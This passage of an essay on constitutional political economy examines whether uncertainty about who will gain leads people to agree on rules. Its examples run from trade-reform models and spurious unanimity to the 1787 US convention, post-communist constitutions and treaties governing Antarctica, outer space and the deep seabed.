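Their example works out as follows for a country of 100 workers. Tariffs protect the industries where 60 of them work, and the other 40 work in export industries. Free trade would bring each of the 40 exporters a gain of 0.2. Of the 60 protected workers, 20 would move into exporting and also gain 0.2, while the other 40 would lose 0.2. That makes 60 winners, 40 losers and a total gain of 4, and everybody knows these figures. If the workers also knew who the 20 movers would be, free trade would win the vote by 60 to 40. But they do not, so each protected worker has a one-in-three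 chance of being a mover, and

expected gain = ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅔ × (−0.2) ≈ −0.067.

All 60 vote no, and the reform fails by 60 to 40. The result does not depend on the workers being irrational or averse to risk.

Uncertainty can also help a reform pass. In a second example, 90 of the 100 workers are in protected industries. Under free trade, the 10 exporters and the 20 protected workers who move would gain 0.3 each, while the other 70 would lose 0.067 each. Because protected workers don't know which of them will move, each expects to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes for a reform that will leave 70 of them worse off.

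Fernandez and Rodrik argued that these two mistakes do not balance out over time, which creates a bias towards the status quo. Voters who adopt a bad reform learn who has lost from it and can repeal it, but if they reject a good one, they never find out who would have gained, so they reject it again. Some voters will also oppose a reform because they expect others to repeal it, and it makes little sense to retrain for an industry that will soon lose its advantage.

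They cite Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey as evidence. Authoritarian governments there opened up trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the new policy. That fits the theory, but firms that had invested in exporting would have defended the policy even if the theory were wrong. Antonio Ciccone's published comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), uses the same trade model to show that such investment can make a reform last. The reform gives people a reason to move into the industries that gain, and after moving they vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full information at the start.

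The first example does not refute Buchanan and Tullock's argument, because the 40 exporters already know that they will gain. Uncertainty gives the protected workers the same interest as each other, but not as the exporters. If none of the 100 knew which industry they would work in, each would have a 60 per cent chance of gaining 0.2 and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. The expected gain would be 0.04, and everyone indifferent to risk would vote yes. Here uncertainty that covers only some of the voters is worse than none, much as a hint divided the players in the Hamburg experiment more than full information or complete ignorance did.

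The example also depends on majority voting. Under a unanimity rule, the reform would fail even if everyone knew how they would fare, because the 40 losers would veto it. Compensation could win them over. If each of the 60 winners paid 0.14, each loser would receive 0.21, and all 100 would be better off than before. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that the winners might not keep a promise to pay, since after the reform they would have the votes to cancel the payments. A constitution that prevented a simple majority from cancelling them might solve this, provided people obeyed it.

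### Agreeing because each expects to win

Ana and Ben, the two farmers with identical interests, disagreed about a voting rule because they made different predictions. Different predictions can also lead people with opposed interests to agree. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. A man who thinks his chance of winning is p wants to fight if p − 5(1 − p) is above zero, so p must be above five-sixths, or about 83 per cent. Each man thinks his chance is at least 85 per cent, so both want the duel. But their true chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, and at even odds each would expect a loss of 2.

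Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, named this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". In his example, a poor country with old traditions is considering a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring a flood of foreign goods. The rest want to preserve it and expect only a little extra traffic. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation is willing to pay. Mongin argued that the organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to build, because the people's reasons conflict and give an outsider no basis for choosing between them.

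The men agree to the duel because each believes he will win, and at least one of them is mistaken, whereas people who swap apples for oranges differ only in their tastes, which cannot be mistaken. Wicksell and Buchanan took unanimous consent as a sign that everyone will probably gain, but it is not such a sign when people consent only because each expects to beat the others. Gilboa and his co-authors concluded only that society cannot justify the duel by pointing to the men's agreement, not that somebody should stop it.

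Hirshleifer had noticed the same thing about horse racing. Suppose a race costs $100 to stage, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. If several owners are each sure their own horse will win them $90, they will gladly share the cost, and society will be $95 poorer.

Constitutional rules can also win this kind of support. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, consider a group divided over an amendment, in which supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of the voters are on their side. Someone proposes a two-thirds rule, and everybody accepts it because they expect to win under it. The rule passes Buchanan and Tullock's test of unanimity, but at least one side is wrong and will find out at the first vote.

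Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a test to tell such agreements from sound ones. Consent counts only if everyone could share some belief that would make them all want the deal. The duel fails because no estimate of the odds gives both men a better than five-sixths chance. The agreement between the hill farmer and the valley farmer passes, even if they disagree about the weather, because both would want it at even odds. The villagers' insistence on unanimity also passes because a one-in-three chance of losing would lead all of them to reject majority rule.

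Agreement about the odds is not always reliable either. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Each sees only his own ball and has to say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Both happen to draw white. Each assumes that the other drew black, so both answer "odd". Anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls are white, so the number is even. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler hold that society should follow unanimous preferences when people agree on the probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that everyone might have chosen differently if they had pooled what they knew.

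So people should share evidence about how well a rule works before they agree, because it helps everyone choose. This is compatible with the Hirshleifer effect, whose lesson applies to news about who will be lucky, because that news turns people against each other. Unfortunately, people often learn both at once. For example, a region that tries out a new voting system will learn how well it works and which party it favours.

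### When nobody knows the odds

The farmers and the duellists all had probabilities in mind, even if some of them were wrong. Under deep uncertainty, a farmer might think that the chance of a wet year is somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent and have no reason to pick a number in between. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler set out a theory of such choices, now known as maxmin expected utility. A person calculates an option's expected utility under every probability they consider possible, and judges the option by the lowest result:

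V(f) = the minimum, over all p in C, of Σ p(s) × u(f(s)).

Here f is the option, C is the set of probabilities the person considers possible, p(s) is the probability of state s, such as a wet year, and u(f(s)) is the utility of the option's outcome in that state. If C contains a single probability, this is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every possible probability, only the worst outcome counts, as in Rawls's maximin.

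This kind of caution can produce agreement. Suppose the hill farmer and the valley farmer are both indifferent to ordinary risk. The hill farmer judges his land by the lowest chance of a wet year, so he values it at 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10 = 34 sacks. The valley farmer judges his by the lowest chance of a dry year and also gets 34. Sharing the harvests gives each of them 50 whatever the weather, so both would sign, even if running the scheme took almost 16 sacks from each of them. If they knew the odds were even, they would value their own harvests at 50 and give up nothing to share them. But vague odds do not guarantee agreement. If the chance of a wet year lay between 55 and 70 per cent, the hill farmer would value his land at 54 and refuse to share.

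The agreement may also be false in much the same way as the duel. Suppose the scheme takes 5 sacks from each farmer, leaving him with 45. Someone indifferent to risk who knew the odds would accept 45 only if his chance of a good year was below 44 per cent, and that cannot be true of both farmers. Each acts as if he were the unlucky one, and together they give up 10 sacks for the scheme. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds a similar problem among people whose beliefs are too imprecise to rank every option. Their unanimity can be spurious even if they all consider the same probabilities possible. A defender of the farmers could answer that they gave up the sacks to avoid depending on odds that nobody knows. That is a good answer only if disliking unknown odds is a taste rather than a mistake.

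Economists have also looked for a consistent way to rank options for a whole society that respects every unanimous preference. They have usually found that when people disagree about probabilities, such a ranking has to follow one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that this problem largely remains even when the ranking can treat ambiguous beliefs much more flexibly. Constitution-makers therefore have some reason to give up the idea that every unanimous preference deserves respect.

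Maxmin expected utility can also make people prefer what they already have. For example, a citizen who is indifferent to risk when the odds are known has a secure income of 50. Under a proposed constitution she would have either 90 or 20, and she knows only that her chance of 90 is between 30 and 70 per cent. Her expected income is therefore between 41 and 69. If she used the middle of that range, 55, she would accept the constitution. Under maxmin she uses the lowest figure, 41, and rejects it. Her pessimism lowers the value of the new constitution but not of her present income, which does not depend on the odds.

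A guarantee for those who do badly can change her mind. If the constitution took 25 from those who did well and gave it to those who did badly, she would have either 65 or 45. The middle of the range of her expected income would still be 55, but the bottom would rise to 51, so she would accept. People who want a new constitution under deep uncertainty may therefore do better to protect those who lose from it than to promise larger average gains.

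Nakada and colleagues asked which voting rule suits a group that knows nothing about its members' future preferences. Like Rae, they count how often each member gets his way. They require only that at least one member gets his way more than half the time, whatever the true probabilities are. If a rule fails this test, then under some probabilities every member would do at least as well with a rule that always reached the opposite decision.

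Unanimity fails this test if exactly one member of a committee of three objects to each proposal and each member is equally likely to be the objector. Each then gets his way a third of the time, compared with two-thirds under majority rule. A two-thirds requirement also fails, because in a committee of nine a series of five-to-four votes in favour would disappoint five members every time. Nakada and colleagues prove that if the number of members is odd, simple majority is the only rule that treats everyone alike and always passes the test. This strengthens Rae's case, which no longer depends on his assumption that members are as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it. But his case still depends on treating a blocked proposal as just as bad as an imposed one.

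### Four conditions for agreement

Together, these models suggest four conditions under which uncertainty should lead people to agree on a rule, provided they sign before new information arrives and cannot withdraw afterwards.

Everyone whose consent the rule needs must have similar prospects. How similar depends on what is at stake. A region with a 35 per cent chance of getting the factory would vote for a railway that cost it 0.3 but not for one that cost it 0.4.

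They also need beliefs that are the same, or at least not too far apart. If the hill farmer and the valley farmer value grain by its square root, both will sign for 50 sacks as long as neither puts his own chance of a good year above about 62 per cent. Both can therefore be somewhat too optimistic and still reach an agreement that is good for them. If they were indifferent to risk, neither could put his chance above 50 per cent.

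Risk aversion gives them that margin, but it helps only when the rule removes a risk they already face. Free trade creates a new risk, so workers who did not know which industry they would end up in might still turn down an average gain of 0.04 if they were cautious enough.

Finally, the status quo must be insecure for everyone. Suppose that the citizen's income of 50 might fall to 10 without a new constitution, and that her chance of keeping the 50 is somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent. She then values her present position at only 22, so she accepts the constitution worth 41 to her, even without the guarantee. If only her neighbours' incomes are at risk, she still has her 50 and can refuse.

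## What constitution-makers have done under uncertainty

At the 1787 convention that drafted the United States Constitution, some delegates argued from uncertainty about their descendants' future. George Mason of Virginia urged the upper classes to protect the rights of the poor, because in a few years their own descendants would be spread through the lowest classes. When Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts proposed limiting the number of new western states so they could never outnumber the Atlantic ones, Roger Sherman of Connecticut replied that the delegates' children and grandchildren were as likely to live in the West as in the old states. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, points out that both men appealed to their colleagues' long-term family interests rather than to their sense of fairness.

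Speeches are weak evidence of what decided the votes. But the convention also recorded how each state voted, and scholars have used that record to work out when delegates followed their interests.

### General questions and particular ones

Twelve states sent delegates to Philadelphia, and each state had one vote. In *The Political Structure of Constitution Making*, Jillson and Eubanks (1984) studied 569 roll calls with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which states tended to vote together. They expected delegates to divide by principle over the general form of government and by interest over matters such as how many seats each state would get, and the voting blocs did change with the subject.

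| Period | Main subject | How the states divided |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May to 9 June | How strong the national government should be | Middle states against those further north and south |
| 11 June to 16 July | Seats in the legislature | Large states against small ones |
| 17 July to 29 August | Executive power and who could hold office | Middle states against those further north and south |
| 4 to 17 September | Choosing the president, powers of the Senate | Small and northern states against large ones, with the South scattered |

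Virginia and Delaware, for example, voted together in the first two weeks, opposed each other over how to allocate seats in Congress, and voted together again from 17 July. Jillson and Eubanks concluded that delegates could be fairly detached about general principles because they could tell little from the debates about how each choice would affect their own states.

That is close to Buchanan and Tullock's explanation, but the votes support only part of their claim. Delegates who could not tell where their interests lay still disagreed, but along different lines. In the first two weeks, when the questions were most general, the two blocs account for 64 per cent of the variation in voting, compared with 51 per cent during the quarrel over seats. Jillson and Eubanks found, however, that only the clashes of interest threatened to break up the convention.

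They identified the principles partly from the speeches, and states in the same region may have shared interests as well as ideas. New York also voted with the supporters of a strong national government in the first weeks, although two of its three delegates were Anti-Federalists who wanted to keep the existing system of representation.

A general agreement could collapse when the details came up. On 19 July the middle states carried a proposal to have electors choose the president. The next day Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut proposed giving each state one, two or three electors according to its population. James Madison objected that nearly every state would end up with three as populations grew. When the large states insisted on electors in proportion to population, New Jersey and Delaware changed sides and helped restore election by the legislature.

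### Once the states knew who would control each chamber

On 16 July the convention adopted the Great Compromise, which gave states seats in the House of Representatives by population and equal votes in the Senate. Dougherty and Hitefield (2023), in *The Effects of the Great Compromise on the Constitutional Convention of 1787*, compared votes before and after that date. Nearly the same people voted in both periods, so any change probably reflects what they had learned about their own power.

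Ten days before the compromise, every small state except New York, which was divided, voted to let only the House originate revenue bills. Four weeks after the compromise, the small states voted against a proposal in the same words, while Virginia switched from opposing the idea to supporting it. Across all motions to strengthen the House relative to the Senate, support fell from 63 to 35 per cent among the small states and rose from 48 to 61 per cent among the large ones. When Virginia expected to be powerful in both chambers, it backed 23 per cent of proposals to weaken the national government, compared with 62 per cent after the compromise.

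Knowing their positions changed how delegates voted, as Buchanan and Tullock would expect, but it did not make agreement harder. The convention passed 70 per cent of motions to strengthen the national government before the compromise and 80 per cent after it, a difference that could be due to chance. It also held more votes per day, rising from 3.9 before the compromise to 10.8 after it.

Gerry had suggested settling the government's powers before deciding who would control it, as someone who believes in the veil might recommend. Madison answered that no one could say which powers were safe to grant until they knew how the states would be represented. People who may lose control of a government to their rivals have good reason to keep it weak, so uncertainty may lead them to agree on very little. The compromise worked by giving each side a chamber where it could defend itself.

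### The delegates' property

The historian Charles Beard claimed in 1913 that most of the delegates gained personally from the government they created. McGuire and Ohsfeldt ran the first rigorous statistical test of this claim in *Economic Interests and the American Constitution* (1984). In a second study, *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues* (1986), they used the votes of up to 53 delegates on individual questions to estimate how the chance of a yes vote varied with a delegate's property and occupation, and with features of his constituents such as their wealth and the number of slaves among them. Delegates who owned slaves or represented slave-owners were more likely to oppose measures that favoured a national government.

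The convention recorded votes by state, not by delegate, so researchers have to infer each delegate's vote from speeches, manuscripts and the votes of his state, as Dougherty and Heckelman explain in *Delegate Votes on 28 Motions at the United States Constitutional Convention, 1787*. A planter also tended to represent other planters, and McGuire and Ohsfeldt acknowledged that this makes it hard to tell his own interests from those of his constituents.

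Heckelman and Dougherty (2013), in *A Spatial Analysis of Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention*, extended this kind of work to more than 600 roll calls. Blackman (2011), in *Analyzing the delegate voting at the constitutional convention to predict the votes*, quotes regression results that link a delegate's overall position to his political experience, whether he was an Anti-Federalist, and whether he owned slaves or private securities. Neither the population of his state nor public securities, which Beard had thought especially important, made a significant difference.

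According to the Independent Institute's review of McGuire's later book, personal interests mattered more for particular clauses than for the overall design. This agrees with Jillson and Eubanks. But slave-owning also influenced votes on how strong the national government should be, which is a very general constitutional question. Planters could presumably see that a strong government might one day interfere with slavery, even without knowing exactly what it would do.

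### Slavery, trade and expected growth

In July the delegates voted on whether to count slaves equally with free people when allocating seats. According to Teaching American History's *The Three-Fifths Clause Revisited*, Delaware, South Carolina and Georgia voted yes and seven states voted no. Mallon (2016), in *The South and Voting on the Three-Fifths Compromise*, notes that the seven included three powerful slave states, Maryland, Virginia and North Carolina. They voted to keep the compromise that counted each slave as three-fifths of a person. So a known interest did not always decide a state's vote, though these states may have preferred a settled bargain to a few more seats.

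The delegates also had to decide how large a majority Congress should need to regulate trade. Buchanan and Tullock's theory covers this kind of question, but every delegate knew which side he would be on. Mason complained that the southern states would be a minority in both chambers and that the majority would follow its own interests. The northern states got their simple majority by letting the Deep South import slaves until 1808. When Charles Pinckney of South Carolina tried to remove the simple-majority rule, his own state and six northern ones voted against him, while Maryland, Virginia, North Carolina and Georgia voted with him. According to Dougherty's *Slavery in the Constitution*, the Deep South also secured the return of fugitive slaves and a ban on export taxes.

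People with opposed and well-known interests thus agreed by trading votes, without any veil. Much of the harm from their agreement fell on the enslaved, who numbered about 700,000 in the United States in 1790 and had no vote. Buchanan and Tullock's test requires the agreement of everyone affected, and the enslaved would surely have refused.

Some delegates were wrongly confident about the future. Southern delegates supported representation by population partly because they expected the South to outnumber the North soon. Georgia was the smallest state, yet it voted with the large states because, as Madison put it, it had "the prospect of soon being a great one". By the early 1820s the North had grown faster, and the South was relying on its equal vote in the Senate, which most southern states had opposed. The future was uncertain, but that did little to make the delegates impartial, because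 many of them thought they knew how things would turn out.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Magna Carta Club*, grants that a veil may apply to some constitutional rules but argues that most are about "permanently locking in existing political advantages". That fits the provisions the delegates protected most heavily. The amending clause barred any amendment on the slave trade before 1808, and it still forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. His description fits less well with the president's four-year term or the ban on retroactive punishment, which gave no state or class an obvious lasting advantage. Caplan had not yet read Magna Carta when he proposed using it to test his view against Buchanan's, which is a fair way to stop either side from choosing convenient examples.

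### Before the first free election

Founders of a new democracy may know much less about their strength than the states did in 1787. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that a constitution depends on whether its drafters know the balance of forces. If one side knows it is stronger, it will write rules that suit it, which will last only as long as it stays stronger. If nobody knows who will win, each side will want protection in case it loses, so Przeworski expected the drafters to follow maximin and adopt checks and balances that limit the winner. He also expected these constitutions to last longer, but he supported this with brief examples rather than a systematic comparison.

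One reason losers might keep to the rules, Przeworski argues in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, is that they expect to take turns in office. Suppose the winning party gets 70 per cent of the benefits of government, the loser gets 30, and a party that fights can expect 40. A loser that expects to win half of all future elections will average 50, so it accepts defeat if it is patient, but one that expects to win only one in ten will average 34, so it fights.

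In 1989, when the balance of forces in Poland was unknown, the Communist government agreed in talks with the opposition to free elections for a new Senate, decided by majority voting. The opposition movement Solidarity then won 99 of the 100 seats. The Communists would hardly have agreed if they had foreseen this result. They had misjudged their popularity and were not insuring themselves against defeat, as Przeworski's theory requires, so this agreement is closer to the duel that both gentlemen expected to win.

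After that, parties in the region had a better idea of their strength. Elster reports that the small Communist and ex-Communist parties in Poland and Czechoslovakia insisted on proportional representation, which small parties usually prefer. In Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel's movement, Civic Forum, would probably have swept the elections under majority voting. Havel also preferred majority voting in principle, because it lets people choose individuals instead of parties. His group chose proportional representation anyway, because it wanted every political tendency in the first parliament, including the Communists. The group knew that majority voting would favor it, so people do not always have to be uncertain about their own position to choose impartial rules.

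Elster compared the new constitutions of Eastern Europe to see whether the bodies that wrote them had favoured themselves. The drafting assemblies also served as ordinary parliaments, and they generally gave parliament much power and the president little. Single-chamber assemblies usually created single-chamber parliaments. Czech deputies gave themselves such strong immunity from prosecution that they escaped even traffic penalties. But several countries created strong constitutional courts that could strike down parliament's laws. Elster could not explain this by institutional interest, since no court had taken part in the drafting.

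In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg treated constitutional courts as a form of insurance. He argued that a party that expects to stay in power wants a weak court, while a party that may lose wants one strong enough to protect it in opposition. He compared Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. In Taiwan a single party dominated for decades, and the court gained independence only slowly. In South Korea in 1987, rival camps of similar strength negotiated the constitution before a presidential election that any of them might have won. They created a constitutional court of nine judges, with the president, the legislature and the chief justice each choosing three.

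Suppose a strong court makes a party worse off by 10 units when it governs and better off by 15 when it is in opposition. The party wants the court if its chance of losing the election is above 40 per cent. With two parties, both want it only if each has between a 40 and a 60 per cent chance of losing. If the gain in opposition were 30, the range would widen to 25 to 75 per cent. Outside the range, the weaker party still wants the court but the stronger one refuses. So the two parties agree on a court only when the election is uncertain enough, though a party certain to lose would also want one.

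Romania fits the theory well. The National Salvation Front held about two-thirds of the seats in the parliament that wrote the 1991 constitution, which allowed a two-thirds parliamentary majority to overrule the constitutional court. But politicians elsewhere may have created strong courts for other reasons, such as admiration for the German court or a wish to satisfy Western governments. Elster also suggests that the Hungarian drafters may not have foreseen how powerful their court would become.

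A party that knows it is about to lose power may want the same protections. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, use data from around the world since 1800 to show that outgoing authoritarian elites have often designed democratic constitutions to protect themselves. These elites have used legal immunities, friendly constitutional courts and rules requiring large majorities for amendments. Such a constitution may read much like one written behind a veil, so researchers also need to know what its drafters expected.

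### Veils made on purpose

Constitution-makers can also write rules that keep later officials uncertain about who will gain from their decisions. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, calls these veil rules and compares them to the screen that orchestras put between musicians and judges at auditions. A blind trust, for example, lets an official make decisions without knowing whether they will enrich her. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule instead takes the decision away from an official who knows how she would gain, such as a judge who owns shares in one of the parties to a case.

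General laws can create this kind of uncertainty. The United States Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish named people or groups without a trial. A legislator who has to write a law for everyone runs some risk that it will one day apply to her or her friends. But Vermeule shows that generality is not enough if a law can punish past acts. Legislators could safely impose the death penalty on everyone who had ever stolen if they knew that neither they nor their allies had. The Constitution therefore also bans retroactive punishment.

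Delaying when a rule takes effect makes people decide about a more distant future, in which their own position is less certain. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in the pay of members of Congress cannot take effect until after the next election of representatives, so members who vote for a rise do not know whether they will receive it. How uncertain they are depends on their chance of re-election. A member with an even chance can expect half the benefit, but one with a 90 per cent chance can expect nearly all of it.

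Drawing lots is the most direct way to create a veil of uncertainty, but Vermeule finds that constitutional law hardly uses it. In a modest example from the Texas constitution, the whole state senate stands for election after each redrawing of districts, and the winners draw lots for terms of two or four years, so no faction can give its own members the longer terms. In 1791 the members of the French constituent assembly feared that they would give too much power to a legislature they expected to join, so they barred themselves from the first one. Vermeule points out that they could have created a veil by filling the new legislature at random.

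Veil rules are rare, perhaps because they can keep lawmakers from using facts about who will gain from a law, which lawmakers often need to decide well. For example, a legislature that may pass only general laws cannot easily help one town after a flood. Vermeule accepts this explanation but considers it too flexible, because it could fit almost any pattern of veil rules. Wherever a constitution lacked them, one could say that the information was valuable.

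Vermeule puts more weight on motivation. A legislator who cannot tell whom a bill will help has less reason to write it or fight for it, so veil rules reduce selfish activity by reducing activity in general. The framers feared that Congress would do too much and the president too little, and the Constitution imposes more veil rules on Congress than on the president or the courts. Vermeule presents this as an interpretation of the document, not a historical finding about why the framers wrote it that way.

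People choosing a constitution may face the same problem. If they cannot tell what they stand to gain, they may not think writing one is worth the trouble.

### How often drafters are behind a veil

A crisis can supply the missing motivation. Elster found that countries rarely write new constitutions except after an upheaval such as a revolution, a defeat in war or the collapse of a regime. Sweden's constitution of 1974 is one of his few exceptions. A crisis makes the status quo insecure, so this is probably the condition for agreement that drafters satisfy most often. But the status quo may be worse for some than for others. In 1787 the small states already had an equal vote under the Articles of Confederation, the existing agreement among the states, and Delaware had instructed its delegates to keep the equal vote.

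Similar prospects are much less common. Delegates know how large their states are, and slave-owners know what they own. Parties usually learn their rough strength at the first free election. Drafters are most likely to have similar prospects when they write rules before that election, or when they settle general questions whose answers do not favour any obvious group. Even then, they may underestimate how uncertain their prospects are, as the southern delegates and the Polish Communists did.

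Constitutions also have shorter lives than the theory might suggest. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* estimates that more than half last less than twenty years. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of a democratic constitution at sixteen years. If constitutions failed at a constant rate, only about 27 per cent would last thirty years and 11 per cent fifty. A politician of 40 who knew these figures would expect to outlive the constitution she was drafting, so she would have less reason to think about distant and unpredictable decisions. Most drafters may expect their own constitution to last longer, however, which would make them more cautious than the record warrants.

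*Behind a Veil of Ignorance?* (2015), edited by Louis Imbeau and Steve Jacob, considers how uncertainty affects the design of real constitutions. Stefan Voigt's chapter examines how useful the idea of a veil is in constitutional economics. Clercy's chapter, "Uncertainty and the General Interest in the American Constitution", tests the claim that uncertainty leads drafters to serve the general interest instead of their own. This is hard to test on a single constitution because nobody can observe what the same people would have written if they had known more. Dougherty and Hitefield come closer by comparing the same states' votes before and after the Great Compromise, as those states' expectations changed.

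The historical record therefore suggests that the veil's conditions hold for some clauses in many constitutions but rarely for a whole constitution. Even the delegates at Philadelphia did not rely on unanimous consent. The Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to any change, and Rhode Island had not sent delegates. The convention disregarded that requirement and declared that the new Constitution would take effect once nine of the thirteen states ratified it.

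## Treaties written before states knew who would gain

Treaties are a harder test of the veil than constitutions. A state that joined the American union faced federal courts, and eventually an army, if it broke the rules. A treaty binds only the governments that accept it, so every party has consented, as Buchanan and Tullock's test requires. But no higher authority can hold the parties to it, and they can usually leave, as the Outer Space Treaty allows on a year's notice. If governments agreed because they did not know who would gain, the agreement has to hold once they find out, without the referee Buchanan expected citizens to appoint.

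The political scientist Oran Young thought that uncertainty helped governments reach agreement. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why governments create common rules for some cross-border problems but fail to do so for others that look similar. If negotiators knew every possible deal and what it was worth to each side, they would only have to bargain over how to divide the gains. Young argued that governments writing lasting rules know neither, so they put more effort into finding arrangements that benefit everyone. He did not think uncertainty was enough, and in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) he gave much of the credit for successful agreements to individual negotiators.

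In *Sugaring off* (2012), Young observed that the thicker the veil, the more governments attach conditions to their promises, insist on easy exits or limit how long the rules will last. He also thought uncertainty made them more open to arguments about fairness. But conditions, exits and time limits weaken the veil. Brennan and Buchanan's dairy farmer is uncertain because the rule will last, while a government that can leave after ten years only has to predict those ten years.

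### Freezing the claims to Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay fired over the heads of a British party trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. Nobody knew what lay under the ice or whether anyone would ever be able to extract it. Each government knew which claims were its own but was uncertain what they were worth.

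Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Under the treaty, no party gives up its territorial claim, and nothing done while it is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. The treaty also bans new claims, military bases and nuclear explosions, and lets the governments that run it inspect any station at any time. Claimants could accept these terms even if they were uncertain about little, because their legal positions stayed intact. Even so, *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995) lists Antarctica among the cases where agreement took two decades or more.

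Higher oil prices in the 1970s made governments more interested in Antarctic minerals. In 1988 the parties completed a convention that would have allowed mining under strict rules, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 the parties signed a protocol that banned mining. The ban has no end date, though the parties can lift it at any time by unanimous agreement. From 2048, any government with a vote under the treaty can call a conference that could change the protocol without unanimous agreement, but mining would stay illegal until binding rules for it were in force.

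### Owning the Moon and owning its ice

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, either might have reached the Moon first, so their prospects were more alike than those of the Antarctic claimants. The treaty, signed in January 1967, bars any nation from appropriating the Moon by claiming, using or occupying it, "or by any other means". Two and a half years later American astronauts planted a flag there, and Congress declared by law that the flag was not a claim to territory. The United States kept the agreement after learning that it had won, as Buchanan and Tullock's theory requires, but it gave up little by doing so, because no one could use land on the Moon profitably.

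Other countries objected once they learned that their geography might be valuable. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of orbit above them where a satellite stays over the same spot on the ground. They could not enforce the claim, and the countries with satellites ignored it.

The Outer Space Treaty does not settle whether a company may own what it digs up. Fishermen own their catch even though nobody owns the high seas, and by analogy a company could own ice it takes from a lunar crater. But a company that removes all the ice has arguably appropriated the crater by use, which the treaty forbids. The 1979 Moon Agreement declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its parties to set rules for sharing them once extraction became feasible, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

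Space probes have since found ice near the lunar poles, where only a few sites also get nearly constant sunlight. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The United States and seven partners launched the Artemis Accords in 2020, a set of principles under which extraction is not in itself appropriation. More than fifty countries have signed, but China and Russia have not. A United Nations working group is due to recommend principles on space resources in 2027. The ban on claiming territory has held, but as mining comes closer, states disagree about whether extraction counts as appropriation, which the negotiators left vague.

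### The seabed as common heritage

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that rich countries would take the metals on the deep ocean floor unless everyone agreed on rules first. Lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt lie there in enormous numbers. In 1970 the Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind", by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions.

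No one knew when mining would be profitable or which sites were best, but governments had a good idea of who would do the mining. A handful of industrial countries had the companies and technology, some others mined the same metals on land and feared the competition, and most countries were in neither group. The declaration could pass because its central phrase had no settled meaning. Many developing countries took it to mean that the minerals belonged to everyone jointly, while the United States thought companies remained free to mine until a treaty set other terms. This resembles Mongin's example of the bridge that everyone wanted for incompatible reasons.

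Governments took until 1982 to turn the phrase into a convention. It created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and run its own mining company. The rules limited production to protect mines on land, required private firms to sell their technology to the Authority's company, and allowed a later conference to change the system by a three-quarters vote. The convention also requires the Authority to share its revenue fairly among countries, regardless of location. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022), this revenue will come mainly from royalties and similar payments.

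One clause of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was designed to create a veil of uncertainty. A company that applies for a seabed mining site must propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority then picks one part to keep for its own company or for developing countries. A company that offered parts worth 80 and 20 might end up with the 20, so it has good reason to divide the area evenly.

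The United States found the rest of the system unacceptable. President Reagan's administration reopened the negotiations in 1981 and refused to sign the convention, which passed by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) describe how seabed law then developed separately under the convention and through national laws and arrangements among mining countries that had stayed outside it.

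By the early 1990s metal prices had fallen and commercial mining looked decades away. Governments rewrote the rules in 1994, dropping the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the power to change the system by a three-quarters vote. Bräuninger and König (2000) point out that the new rules gave mining investors, large consumers of the metals, and producers a collective veto each. As at Philadelphia, the parties accepted a common authority once each side had a chamber to defend itself in. Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it.

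Demand for battery metals later revived interest in mining. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsored a subsidiary of a Canadian firm called The Metals Company, invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules. The Authority missed the deadline. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law that covers international waters, and The Metals Company applied within days.

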